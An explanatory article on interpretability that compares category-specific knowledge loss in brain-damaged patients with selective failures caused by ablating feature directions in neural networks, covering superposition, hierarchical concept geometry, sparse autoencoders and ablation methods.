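# How neural networks organise concepts across features, and why removing some features causes selective failures

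## Features, ablation and the question of modality or category

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task, such as labelling photographs or continuing a text, by adjusting a very large number of internal connections. The task usually requires it to treat different inputs as the same kind. For example, it should label both a spaniel seen from the side and a terrier seen from the front as "dog". To do this, the network must represent a concept. Researchers rarely find a whole concept in one place. The concept "dog" involves many parts of the network, and many of those parts also help represent "cat" and "horse". When researchers switch off some of them, the network may stop recognising animals but still recognise vehicles, or stop recognising faces but still recognise nearly everything else.

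These selective failures are evidence about how a network organises what it has learned, but researchers disagree about what determines that organisation. Concepts might share parts of the network because they belong to the same category, such as living things, because they arrive through the same channel, image or text, or because we know them by the same sort of property, such as how they look. Neurologists and psychologists debated much the same question about brain-damaged patients forty years ago, and the competing explanations come largely from that debate.

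### Units, features and ablation

Each layer of a neural network holds a list of numbers computed from the layer before. Each number is called a unit, and its value for a particular input is its activation. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) describe simple units that pass activation to each other over weighted connections, where the weight sets how strongly one unit affects the next.

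Suppose a toy network labels pictures as dog, cat, hammer or spoon. Fur in a picture raises the values of two units in a middle layer, while a metallic shine raises the first and lowers the second. Neither unit is a "fur unit", because the first also rises for shine, and the second stays at its resting value for a picture of a cat beside a spoon, just as it does for a picture with neither fur nor metal. Fur corresponds to both units rising together, and shine to the first rising as the second falls. Each of these joint patterns is a feature, meaning a direction in the layer's activation space (all the combinations of values its units can take) whose strength tracks some property of the input. A feature may coincide with a single unit, but often it does not.

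Ablation means removing the contribution of chosen units or features from a trained network and observing what changes. In a brain, such damage is called a lesion. Guest and colleagues note that ablating a unit is the same as cutting all its outgoing connections. Ablating the first unit of the toy network degrades the signals for both fur and shine, so all four labels become less reliable. If we ablate the fur feature instead, we remove only the amount by which the two units rise together. The network then gets dog and cat wrong but still labels hammer and spoon correctly.

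The network failed on animals because it lost its fur feature, and it would also have trouble with a fur hat. It never had an animal feature, although someone who saw only the results would say it had lost one.

### The patients

Herpes simplex encephalitis is a viral brain infection that tends to damage both temporal lobes. Warrington and Shallice (1984), in *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, examined four people who had partly recovered from it and who seemed, in the clinic, to know much more about objects than about animals, plants or food. Two of them, J.B.R., a 23-year-old electronics student, and S.B.Y., a 48-year-old naval officer, spoke fluently enough for detailed testing. Each tried to name or describe 48 pictures of animals and plants and 48 of inanimate objects, then tried to define the same names when they heard them. The names in the two sets were about equally common.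 Three judges gave credit for any reasonable sign that the patient knew what the thing was.

| Patient | Living things, from pictures | Objects, from pictures | Living things, from spoken names | Objects, from spoken names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.B.R. | 6% | 90% | 8% | 79% |
| S.B.Y. | 0% | 75% | 0% | 52% |

J.B.R. defined a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers", but said he didn't know when asked about a parrot. S.B.Y. could explain an umbrella but thought a wasp was a "bird that flies". Both could usually still say what broad kind of thing a word referred to. J.B.R. did so for 90 per cent of the living things he heard named, so he had mainly lost the knowledge that distinguishes one animal or plant from another.

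Trouble finding words does not explain the gap. When Warrington and Shallice asked J.B.R. to mime a suitable action for real foods and objects, he succeeded with 20 per cent of the foods and 65 per cent of the objects. The other two patients could not give definitions, so they matched a spoken word to one of five pictures, where guessing would score 20 per cent. K.B. got 45 per cent of the animals and 85 per cent of the objects. I.N.G. had a much smaller gap, with 80 per cent of the animals and 97 per cent of the objects correct.

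More than a hundred cases of category-specific deficits had been published by 2009, when Mahon and Caramazza described the overall pattern in *Concepts and Categories*, drawing on a 2003 review by Capitani and colleagues. Most of the patients have more trouble with living things than with nonliving ones, and a minority show the reverse. Some losses are narrower. In *Category-specific naming deficit following cerebral infarction* (1985), Hart, Berndt and Caramazza described a patient who could not reliably name fruits and vegetables but performed normally on a large battery of other language tests. Other patients have lost mainly animals, or mainly knowledge about people.

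### Why the reverse case matters

A dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another, is weak evidence on its own. Animals may be harder to identify than tools, because they look more alike or because city dwellers seldom see them, and general damage would then impair the recognition of animals first. Mahon and Caramazza acknowledge that items drawn at random from different categories often differ in familiarity, word frequency and visual complexity. Warrington and Shallice tried to address this by retesting S.B.Y. on drawings with published familiarity ratings. He identified 13 per cent of the animals and 60 per cent of the objects, and the category effect remained after a statistical adjustment, though the adjustment could not account for unmeasured differences.

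A second patient with the opposite pattern is better evidence. Warrington and Shallice could cite V.E.R., who had trouble with the names of inanimate objects but understood those of foods, animals and plants. Hillis and Caramazza (1991), in *Category-Specific Naming and Comprehension Impairment*, then reported two patients with damage mainly in the left temporal lobe. On the same tests, one did disproportionately well with animals and the other disproportionately badly. This is a double dissociation. If animals were just harder than other categories, no patient should do better with animals than with the easier categories.

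In the toy network, ablating fur causes failures on dog and cat, while ablating shine causes failures on hammer and spoon. This is a clean double dissociation, yet both features run through the same two units. A double dissociation between animals and objects therefore does not show that they occupy separate parts of the brain. It rules out the explanation that one category is simply harder than the other, but leaves open how the knowledge is arranged.

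### Three explanations

Warrington and Shallice proposed that the brain stores different types of knowledge separately, an idea now known as the sensory/functional theory. Lions, tigers and leopards can be told apart by their coats, but hardly by what they do. Chalk, crayons and pencils are all used for writing and drawing, but on different surfaces. Damage to a store of sensory knowledge should therefore impair knowledge of living things, and damage to a store of functional knowledge that of artefacts, even though neither store is organised by category.

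The theory also implies that a patient should lose some nonliving categories and keep some living ones, as J.B.R. did. When he was asked to define twelve words from each of 26 categories, he got two musical instruments right, while a healthy man of similar age and occupation got all twelve. He also did badly on cloths and precious stones, yet he defined ten of the twelve body parts. Cloths and precious stones fitted the theory reasonably well, since people tell them apart by look and feel. The instruments and body parts puzzled Warrington and Shallice at first. Later supporters of the theory explained both by saying that we know instruments by shape and sound, much as we know animals, and body parts through action and touch, much as we know tools.

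Mahon and Caramazza hold that evidence from patients has since refuted the theory's main predictions, which Farah and McClelland had made explicit by building the theory into a small network. If all living things depend on one sensory store, no patient should lose knowledge of fruit and vegetables alone, but some have. A patient who has lost knowledge of animals should do worse on their appearance than on other facts about them. But patients K.C. and E.W. had trouble with animals whether the question was "Does a whale have legs" or "Are dogs domestic animals", and answered similar questions about other things normally. Some patients also have poor visual knowledge but no special difficulty with living things. Laiacona, Capitani and Caramazza (2003), in *Category-specific semantic deficits do not reflect the sensory/functional organization of the brain*, tested another version of the theory,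 which predicts that patients who lose knowledge of living things should also lose knowledge of materials, drinks and other things that people identify by their sensory qualities. Their patient had lost knowledge of living things but not of these other categories.

Gainotti (2015), in *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization. A position paper*, defends a modified theory. He points to patients whose visual knowledge of animals was the most impaired, although critics dispute the methods of some of those studies. He also argues that "functional" is a poor heading, since it lumps together how we handle a thing, what it is for and whatever we have read about it, and it is unclear what the function of a wild animal would be. Healthy people asked to rate their sources of knowledge put vision first for every category, followed by the other senses for living things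 and by action for artefacts. The modified theory seems to me a real improvement on two stores, but it is harder to refute, because each new knowledge type can account for another pattern of loss. Under this theory, colour should also matter especially for fruit and vegetables, but Mahon and Caramazza cite patients who lost knowledge of fruit and vegetables without a matching loss of colour knowledge.

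Caramazza and Shelton's domain-specific hypothesis (1998) is that the grouping is by category. It proposes that natural selection favoured fast recognition of animals, plants, other people and perhaps tools, and gave each its own circuitry. Damage to one of these circuits should remove all types of knowledge about its category, as happened in K.C. and E.W. Very early damage should also be able to have this effect. A patient known as Adam had a stroke when he was one day old. At sixteen he had normal knowledge of nonliving things but had never acquired normal knowledge of living ones, visual or otherwise. An artificial network has no evolutionary history, so the only part of the hypothesis that carries over to it is that features for one category lie or work together, whatever type of property they track.

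On the remaining view, categories differ in how their features occur together, and there are no separate stores. Having eyes goes with being able to see in almost every animal, whereas a fork's tines go with spearing food and little else. Tyler and Moss inferred that mild damage should impair knowledge of living things more and severe damage should impair knowledge of artefacts more. Devlin and colleagues, starting from similar ideas, predicted the opposite order, and according to Mahon and Caramazza neither prediction has clear support. One difficulty is that nobody has settled whether strongly correlated features protect each other from damage or are lost together. The approach does suit diseases that damage the brain diffusely. *Double dissociation of semantic categories in Alzheimer's disease* reports that groups of mild to moderate patients may show no category effect while some individuals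 selectively lose knowledge of natural kinds and others of artefacts. Its model produces such losses from widespread damage.

All three explanations allow a patient or a network to lose knowledge of animals and keep knowledge of tools, so we can only distinguish between them by looking at what else is lost. If knowledge of musical instruments and gemstones disappears too, knowledge type looks like the better explanation. If every sort of fact about animals disappears and hardly anything else does, category looks better. If removing parts at random is enough to produce the effect, there may be no grouping to explain.

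### Two meanings of "modality"

Studies of patients often describe the sensory/functional theory as one of "modality-specific" stores. Modality there means the type of knowledge a feature represents, such as how a thing looks or what it is used for. In work on networks that take both pictures and text, modality usually means the type of input through which a concept arrives. The two meanings are easy to confuse because "visual" can describe either. For example, the fact that a tiger has stripes is visual knowledge even when someone learns it from a book.

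J.B.R. failed on living things whether he saw them or heard their names, so his problem was not confined to one input channel. This does not show whether the knowledge he had lost was mostly visual. People with optic aphasia, by contrast, cannot name an object they see, although some can show how to use it, and they can name the same object by touch. Their failure depends on the input channel but need not affect one category more than another.

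Warrington and Shallice also inferred that meaning is divided by input modality, with one system in the brain for things seen and another for words. When they repeated a picture test, J.B.R. tended to fail on the same items, but failing on a picture did not reliably predict whether he would fail on its spoken name. The evidence for this division is weaker than the evidence for the category effect. It comes almost entirely from objects, because the patients identified too few living things for a comparison, and S.B.Y.'s results for pictures and words agreed in one session.

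A deficit can also depend on both category and input channel. People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise faces by sight but may know the same people by voice. A patient called A.P.A. could recognise faces normally but had poor knowledge about people. Mahon and Caramazza therefore came to think that category and sensory modality jointly constrain how the brain organises knowledge. Six years later, Gainotti thought the evidence still could not settle whether experience or inborn structure produces the categories.

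### Where a feature lies, when it is active and what depends on it

Suppose the toy network also has a feature that tracks grass. It will be active for most photographs of dogs, because most are taken outdoors. But the network may not use this feature to produce the label "dog", in which case ablating it won't make the network worse at recognising dogs. Knowing which inputs activate a feature is therefore not enough to tell which outputs depend on it, which can only be shown by an intervention such as ablation.

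Brain research faces the same gap. Scans show activity in upper parts of the occipital and parietal lobes when people merely look at objects they could pick up, yet Mahon and Caramazza note that researchers do not think these areas are critical for identifying or naming the objects. Lesions come closer to showing dependence, but their effects vary greatly with location. Panis, Torfs and colleagues (2017), in *Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming*, summarise the usual sites: the front and underside of both temporal lobes in patients who have lost knowledge of living things, and frontal and parietal areas of the left hemisphere in those who have lost knowledge of artefacts. A virus or a stroke destroys tissue that lies together, so a patient may lose two kinds of knowledge only because they depend on adjacent areas. In a network, an experimenter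 can remove units from anywhere in a layer, or a feature spread across all of them, and so test dependence without relying on location.

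## How concepts are laid out across feature directions

A network could give each concept its own unit. In such a local code, one unit would activate only for dogs, so switching it off would remove only the concept of dogs. In a distributed code, each concept raises or lowers the activity of many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts. The toy network has a distributed code, so damaging one unit affects several concepts. Whether the damage mostly affects one category depends partly on how the feature directions are oriented relative to one another.

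### Activations as sums of directions

Most research on this layout starts from the linear representation hypothesis. As Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, set it out, each feature has a single direction, a layer's activation is the sum of its features, and only a few features are active for any one input. In symbols:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here h is the list of unit values, w₁ is the direction of the first feature, and f₁ is the strength of that feature for the current input and is usually zero. In the toy network, fur has the direction (1, 1) and shine has the direction (1, −1). A picture with fur at strength 2 and shine at strength 1 gives the unit values 2(1, 1) + 1(1, −1) = (3, 1). Half the sum of the two unit values gives back the strength of fur, 2, and half their difference gives back the strength of shine, 1.

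Related concepts can share one direction and differ in others. Suppose a larger network has four features at right angles to one another, with these strengths:

| Concept | Animal | Implement | Dog or cat | Hammer or spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Hammer | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Spoon | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

If the network relies on these features, setting the "dog or cat" column to zero makes dog and cat identical, but both still count as animals. The patient J.B.R. had lost much the same kind of knowledge about living things. If a single size feature separated dogs from cats and also hammers from spoons, removing it would make the network confuse hammers with spoons too. The loss is selective only to the extent that animals and implements use different directions.

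The best-known evidence for shared directions is that the step from "man" to "woman" in a set of word vectors roughly matches the step from "king" to "queen". Such matches are often poor. When Li and colleagues looked for parallel steps in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, irrelevant directions hid them. One of these directions tracked word length, which distorted the comparison of Austria and Vienna with Switzerland and Bern because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other words. Pairs with the same relation lined up much better after the researchers filtered out these directions.

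### Superposition

Fur and shine share two units, but their directions are at right angles, so neither feature disturbs the other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the features' directions, not by whether single units respond to several things. Superposition means storing more features than the layer has dimensions. With only two units, no third direction can be at right angles to both fur and shine, so a grass feature must overlap with at least one of them. If it overlaps with fur, anyone measuring fur will also pick up some of the grass, which is called interference.

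In the smallest case, two features share one unit, with one raising the unit's value and the other lowering it. If only one feature is present, the sign of the value shows which, and the size shows how strong it is. If both are present, they partly cancel and the reading is wrong. These errors are rare when the features are rare. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, a decoder that sets negative values to zero misses a share of each feature's variance that shrinks toward zero as the features become rarer, whereas any purely linear decoder misses at least half.

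In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks and found that features settled into regular arrangements such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how these networks pack more features into shared dimensions, at nearly right angles, as the features become rarer. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of their findings would carry over to real networks.

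Overlap could make an ablation affect unrelated concepts, since removing the fur direction would also remove part of the grass direction. But how much two features interact in practice depends on more than the angle between them. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) measure interaction by multiplying three quantities: the overlap between the directions, how often both features are active, and the average product of their strengths when they are. Two features with an overlap of 0.5 that are active together on 1 per cent of inputs, with an average product of 4, have an interaction of 0.5 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.02. Another pair with the same average product may overlap by only 0.1 but be active together on half of all inputs, which gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.2, ten times as much. This measure describes how features combine inside a layer, and Costa and Tolooshams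 note that it does not by itself imply benefit or harm to the network's behaviour.

### The geometry of a hierarchy

A language model has an output vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. It gives a high probability to tokens whose vectors point the same way as the current activation. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) studied these vectors in Gemma and LLaMA-3. It used more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, with "dog" under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal".

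Park and colleagues argue that the vector for "animal" should give the same reading for every animal word and zero for other words. Moving an activation from "mammal" to "bird" should change which animal the model names, but not the probability that it names an animal. The animal vector must therefore be at right angles to the difference between its subcategories, because any component of that difference along the animal direction would change the animal reading. By the same reasoning, they place it at right angles to whatever "mammal" adds to "animal". The table of dogs and hammers has this property, since dog minus cat is (0, 0, 2, 0), which is zero in the animal column.

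On this account, a category also has the shape of a polytope, a flat-faced shape that can have any number of dimensions. For example, the vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish are the corners of a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues predicted both the right angles and the polytopes, and found roughly what they had predicted.

However, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found much the same geometry where it should not exist. They ran the same code on five nonsense categories, each made of about a hundred unrelated objects, and the pattern still appeared. They also found that joy was at right angles to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Even random output vectors from an untrained model produced the pattern.

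Golechha and colleagues give two reasons. First, Park and colleagues had already "whitened" the vectors, which means rescaling them so that the set is equally spread out in every direction. This pushes individual vectors towards right angles with each other. Second, Gemma's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and random directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two of them typically differs from zero by only about 1/√2048, or 0.02.

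The right angles that the theory requires cannot distinguish a category the model has learned from one that somebody has made up. For example, if whitening has made the vectors of six tokens, a to f, exactly perpendicular and of length one, we can arbitrarily call a, b and c a category and represent it by the average of their vectors. The dot product of this average with a is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. The category vector is therefore exactly perpendicular to the difference between a and the category vector, as the theory requires. Golechha and colleagues add the three vectors instead of averaging them, which breaks this result but not their argument.

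A harder test is whether the layout of one part of a hierarchy predicts the layout of another. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) learned linear maps between the vectors of things and the vectors of the groups containing them, using the intermediate layers of four models. They then tested the maps on unseen branches. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method chose the right parent group for 72 per cent of organisms and 89 per cent of people, compared with 44 and 47 per cent for averaging the members of each group.

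The hierarchical information occupied about 150 to 250 of the roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions in each layer. Domains such as organisms, people and places tended to use different dimensions, although the arrangement within each domain was similar. This is closer to organisation by category than anything in the output vectors. It is consistent with a network in which removing the organism directions would leave concepts of people and places intact, but Sakata and colleagues did not test this.

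They edited the activations for prompts such as "Paris is part of" by subtracting the vector for being part of France and adding the one for Germany, and counted a success if Germany became more probable than France. On the organisms that all four models had answered correctly, finding the parent in Llama 3.2 3B was 90 per cent accurate, and changing it succeeded 65 per cent of the time. For Qwen3 14B, the figures were 80 per cent and 12 per cent. A hierarchy can therefore be easy to read from a layer even when edits along the same directions barely affect the output. Even a successful edit shows only that a direction can change the output, and the model might still answer correctly without it.

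### How word co-occurrence can produce the hierarchy

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) argue that this geometry can be explained without anything designed for hierarchies. They begin with word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector and learns only from which words occur near each other. Their derivation can be followed using an example with just four words.

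1. For each pair of words, compare P(i, j), the probability of finding them together, with P(i)P(j), the probability if they were unrelated. Nava and Wyart use the score M = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)), which is close to the logarithm of the ratio between the two when that ratio is near one.

2. Words that are closer in WordNet occur together more often. Nava and Wyart measured this and found that the average score falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words. Suppose, then, that a word scores 1 with itself, flower and tree score 0.5 with each other, bird and fish also score 0.5, and any plant scores 0.2 with any animal.

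3. Word2vec builds its vectors approximately from the leading eigenvectors of this table of scores. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, one per word, that keeps its form when multiplied by the table and only grows or shrinks. Swapping flower with tree, or both plants with both animals, leaves the table unchanged, and this symmetry determines the patterns. One has the same value for all four words. Another is positive for plants and negative for animals. The remaining two separate flower from tree and bird from fish.

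4. The factor by which a pattern grows, its eigenvalue, determines how widely it spreads the words. The uniform pattern has 1 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.9. The split between plants and animals has 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.1, and each finer split has 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The broad split comes before the finer ones as long as two plants occur together more often than a plant and an animal.

5. Scaling each pattern to length one and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the word vectors:

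| Word | Common to all | Plant or animal | Flower or tree | Bird or fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tree | 0.69 | 0.52 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bird | 0.69 | −0.52 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fish | 0.69 | −0.52 | 0 | −0.5 |

The average of the two plant vectors is (0.69, 0.52, 0, 0), and flower minus tree is (0, 0, 1, 0). These are at right angles, as Park and colleagues predicted for a parent and the differences among its children. Here this relation follows from counts of word pairs. Nava and Wyart prove the general result for complete trees with two branches at each node, including the parent words.

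They then tested it on trees of fifteen words sampled from WordNet, using up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. The leading patterns in both word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's output vectors matched the predicted patterns much better than they did after the words were shuffled. The result was similar without whitening, so the objection from Golechha and colleagues applies less to it.

Nava and Wyart also built vectors from their fitted co-occurrence curve alone and reproduced the near-right angles between parents and what their children add. The angles moved well away from 90 degrees when they paired children with the wrong parents, but this comparison cannot show that the categories are real, because invented categories can produce the same pattern. With six tokens, a to f, an invented category of a, b and c passes the test with its member a, while one of d, e and f fails it with a. The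 coarse-to-fine order of the splits is better evidence, because an arbitrary grouping would not predict it.

Category structure can therefore arise in a network trained only on text. Word2vec has no vision, no experience of using tools and no evolutionary history, yet its vectors separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish. Category grouping in a language model's features is thus not, by itself, evidence for inborn circuits or for separate stores of visual and functional knowledge. The derivation is closest to the view that categories come from patterns of co-occurrence, although here the patterns are among words rather than properties of objects. However, the people who wrote the text had seen animals and used tools. That experience may have affected which words they put together, and some of the network's grouping could come from it.

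Nava and Wyart's derivation does not cover ambiguous words or how a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learns. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, examined 23 language models from six families and found that the relations between concepts were similar across models. They report that this similarity cannot be fully explained by co-occurrence statistics and collapses when they scramble the surrounding context. The two results are compatible because Hu and colleagues studied words in sentences, while Nava and Wyart explain a single fixed vector for each word.

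### Clusters of features that are active together

Most of this work starts with a hierarchy people had already drawn up. Li and colleagues instead looked for groups among features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of feature directions. Their SAE had about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with an average of 41 active at once.

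They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features were active somewhere in the same block. For each pair of features they calculated the phi coefficient:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

where a counts the blocks in which both features were active, d those in which neither was, and b and c those in which only one was. The result is 1 if the features always appear together and 0 if their appearances are unrelated. A clustering algorithm then grouped features with high scores, without using any information about their directions. Li and colleagues call the resulting groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain.

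To find out whether features in the same lobe also had similar directions, they clustered the features again by the angles between them and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the result with shuffled labels. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and its accuracy on features it had not seen was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions. Chance can't explain these results, but with so many features even a loose match could produce numbers this large.

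The lobes mostly followed types of document. With two lobes, one was most active on computer code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. No lobe corresponded to animals, tools or faces. The method makes this likely because it gives high scores to features that are often active in the same 256 tokens, such as those for dogs and dog leads, even if they belong to different categories. Finer clusters might look more like semantic categories, but two or three lobes are too coarse to show whether they do.

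Li and colleagues did not ablate a lobe, so we can't tell whether removing the code and mathematics lobe would spare ordinary prose. The dictionary is also only an estimate of the model's own features. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

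Some concepts do not fit on a single line. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one variable, such as a temperature, an age or a day of the week. When they plotted the activations from layer 19, the days formed a ring, and colours lay on a curved surface with hue running around it. They call such curved regions manifolds, but leave open whether these meet the strict mathematical definition. In their version of the linear hypothesis, an activation is still a sum, but each term can be a point on a curved surface instead of a multiple of one direction.

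They also gradually moved activations from one region to another, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. The curve therefore affects the output, which the plots alone could not show.

A ring needs two directions, so removing one of them flattens it without deleting it. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a perfect circle with Monday at one end of the horizontal axis. If we remove the vertical direction, only the horizontal positions remain:

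| Day | Position left after the removal |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

A network that relied on this ring would confuse Tuesday with Sunday but could still identify Monday. The failure would be selective even though Monday has no feature of its own. Removing a different direction in the same plane would spare a different day.

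Bhalla and colleagues show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a curved region with a small group of features that together span all of it, or "tile" the region with many features that each cover a small patch. In practice, they found a fragmented mixture of the two. Removing one feature may then damage only one part of a concept, or do very little because neighbouring features cover the same part. They argue that changing a model's behaviour through single features is often unreliable partly because the change pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

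Even a concept that looks like a single point is represented differently in different sentences. Hu and colleagues recorded the representations of about a thousand words in a neutral phrase and then in phrases about their category, their sensory properties or a typical situation. The leading direction accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation in how the words shifted, whereas it would have accounted for nearly all of it if context had shifted every word in the same way. A direction estimated from one kind of sentence may therefore miss part of the same concept in another. Concrete words shifted more uniformly than abstract ones, so this may be less of a problem for "hammer" than for "justice".

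## How features are ablated and how selectivity is measured

To ablate part of a network, researchers must choose which units or features to remove and what value to replace them with. A replacement is necessary because later layers still take a number from every unit as input, and a transformer has no special value that means "nothing here", as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out. Either choice can determine whether the damage looks selective.

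### Replacement values

Suppose a unit has the value 6 for every photograph of an animal and 4 for every photograph of a tool. There are three common ways to ablate it:

| Method | Replacement | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The unit's average over a reference set of inputs | 5, if half the set are animals |
| Resample ablation | The unit's value for another input, drawn at random | Sometimes 6, sometimes 4 |

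Other variants use a different constant. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) tries the unit's most common value, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that harms performance least.

Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference set, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If the reference set contained only animals, the mean would be 6, and the ablated unit would still signal "animal" for every picture. Resampling also gives a different result with each draw. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took replacement values from 15 other prompts. On average this removed almost all of a layer's direct contribution to the output, but the effect varied a lot between draws.

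No ablation method is always the most damaging. Every part of a transformer adds its output to a shared running total, so zeroing an output that is rarely zero can disrupt later parts that the task needs. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation as more aggressive than mean ablation for this reason. But *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that fixing units at their mean did more damage than setting them to zero. The units in those networks could not go below zero, so zero was probably an ordinary value for many of them.

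The choice of replacement value also matters more in some experiments than in others. In *Through the Looking Glass*, when the experiment kept only one set of components and replaced everything else, 33 per cent of the model's predictions survived with zeros and 3 per cent with resampled values. When the experiment replaced only that set, the results with zeros and resampled values differed by just seven points. The choice between zero and the average may hardly matter when an experiment deletes weights instead of activations. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the same damage from both, because the average weight was already close to zero.

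### Removing a direction

To remove a feature that is spread over several units, researchers can use projection, which deletes one direction and keeps the rest. If x is the list of unit values and v is the feature's direction, scaled to length one, the new list is:

x′ = x − (x·v)v

The dot product x·v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the strength of x along v. Multiplying v by that strength gives the feature's share of each unit's value, which the formula subtracts. In the two-unit network, a picture with fur at strength 2 and shine at strength 1 had the values (3, 1). Projecting out fur subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1), which is shine alone. To set the feature to its mean instead of zero, we add back mv, where m is the average strength along v in the reference set.

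Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) explain in *Causal Abstraction* why a standard causal intervention cannot isolate a feature that shares its units with others. A standard intervention replaces the whole rule that produces a variable, for example with a constant. Projection computes the new values from the old ones, so it can change one feature and leave the others in place.

Consider five directions of length one, all at right angles. Direction a stands for animals and t for tools, while d, c and h carry what is distinctive about dogs, cats and hammers:

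dog = a + d, cat = a + c, hammer = t + h

Suppose the network reads "animal" from the strength along a, and scores each name by the dot product between the current activation and the original vector for that concept. For a picture of a dog, the results are:

| Direction removed | What remains | "Animal" reading | Score for "dog" | Score for "cat" | Score for "hammer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | a + d | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
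| a | d | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d | a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing feature a stops the network from classifying the picture as an animal, but "dog" still scores higher than "cat" and "hammer", so a naming test would not detect the loss. Removing feature d makes "dog" and "cat" tie, but the picture still counts as an animal, so a test that asks only whether it shows an animal would not detect that loss. The network would also still name a picture of a cat correctly, because that picture contains no d.

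Neither removal affects the hammer, because its directions are at right angles to a and d. But under superposition, some directions overlap. Suppose t has a cosine of 0.6 with a, so that t = 0.6a + 0.8u, where u is at right angles to a. Removing a leaves only 0.8u, which shortens t from length 1 to 0.8. If the network still measures tools along the original t, the hammer's reading falls further, from 1 to 0.64. This collateral damage may not cause an error. If the threshold for classifying something as a tool is 0.5, the network will still classify the hammer correctly, but at a threshold of 0.7 it will not. It therefore helps to measure the scores behind the answers as well as the number of correct answers.

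Researchers seldom know a concept's direction in advance. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes iterative nullspace projection, in which researchers train a linear classifier to detect the concept from the network's activations and then project out the direction the classifier relies on. They repeat this with new classifiers trained on what is left, to remove any further traces. If the network then performs worse, it was probably using the concept. The method removes only information that a linear classifier can find, and it can also remove too much. For example, if most of the animal photographs were taken on grass, a classifier for animals may partly rely on grass, and projection would then remove information about grass too.

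### Choosing what to remove

The simplest way to choose units is by activation, taking those that are most often or most strongly active for a category. The trouble is that some units are active for almost everything. Contrast methods instead look for units that respond differently to one category than to others. The class selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues introduced with their ablations of image networks, is one such measure:

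selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average across all other classes. If activity cannot be negative, the index ranges from 0, for a unit equally active for every class, to 1, for a unit active for only one class.

The index depends on how the classes are defined. Suppose a unit's average activity is 8 for dogs, 8 for cats, and 0 for hammers and spoons. If each of the four is a class, μ_rest is (8 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2.67, and the index is 5.33/10.67 = 0.5. If the classes are animals and implements, the index is 1. A unit that separates two categories perfectly can thus have only a moderate index when the classes are narrower. Morcos and colleagues add that a unit with a little information about every class will have a low index. Like any measure of activity, the index does not measure whether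 the network's output depends on the unit.

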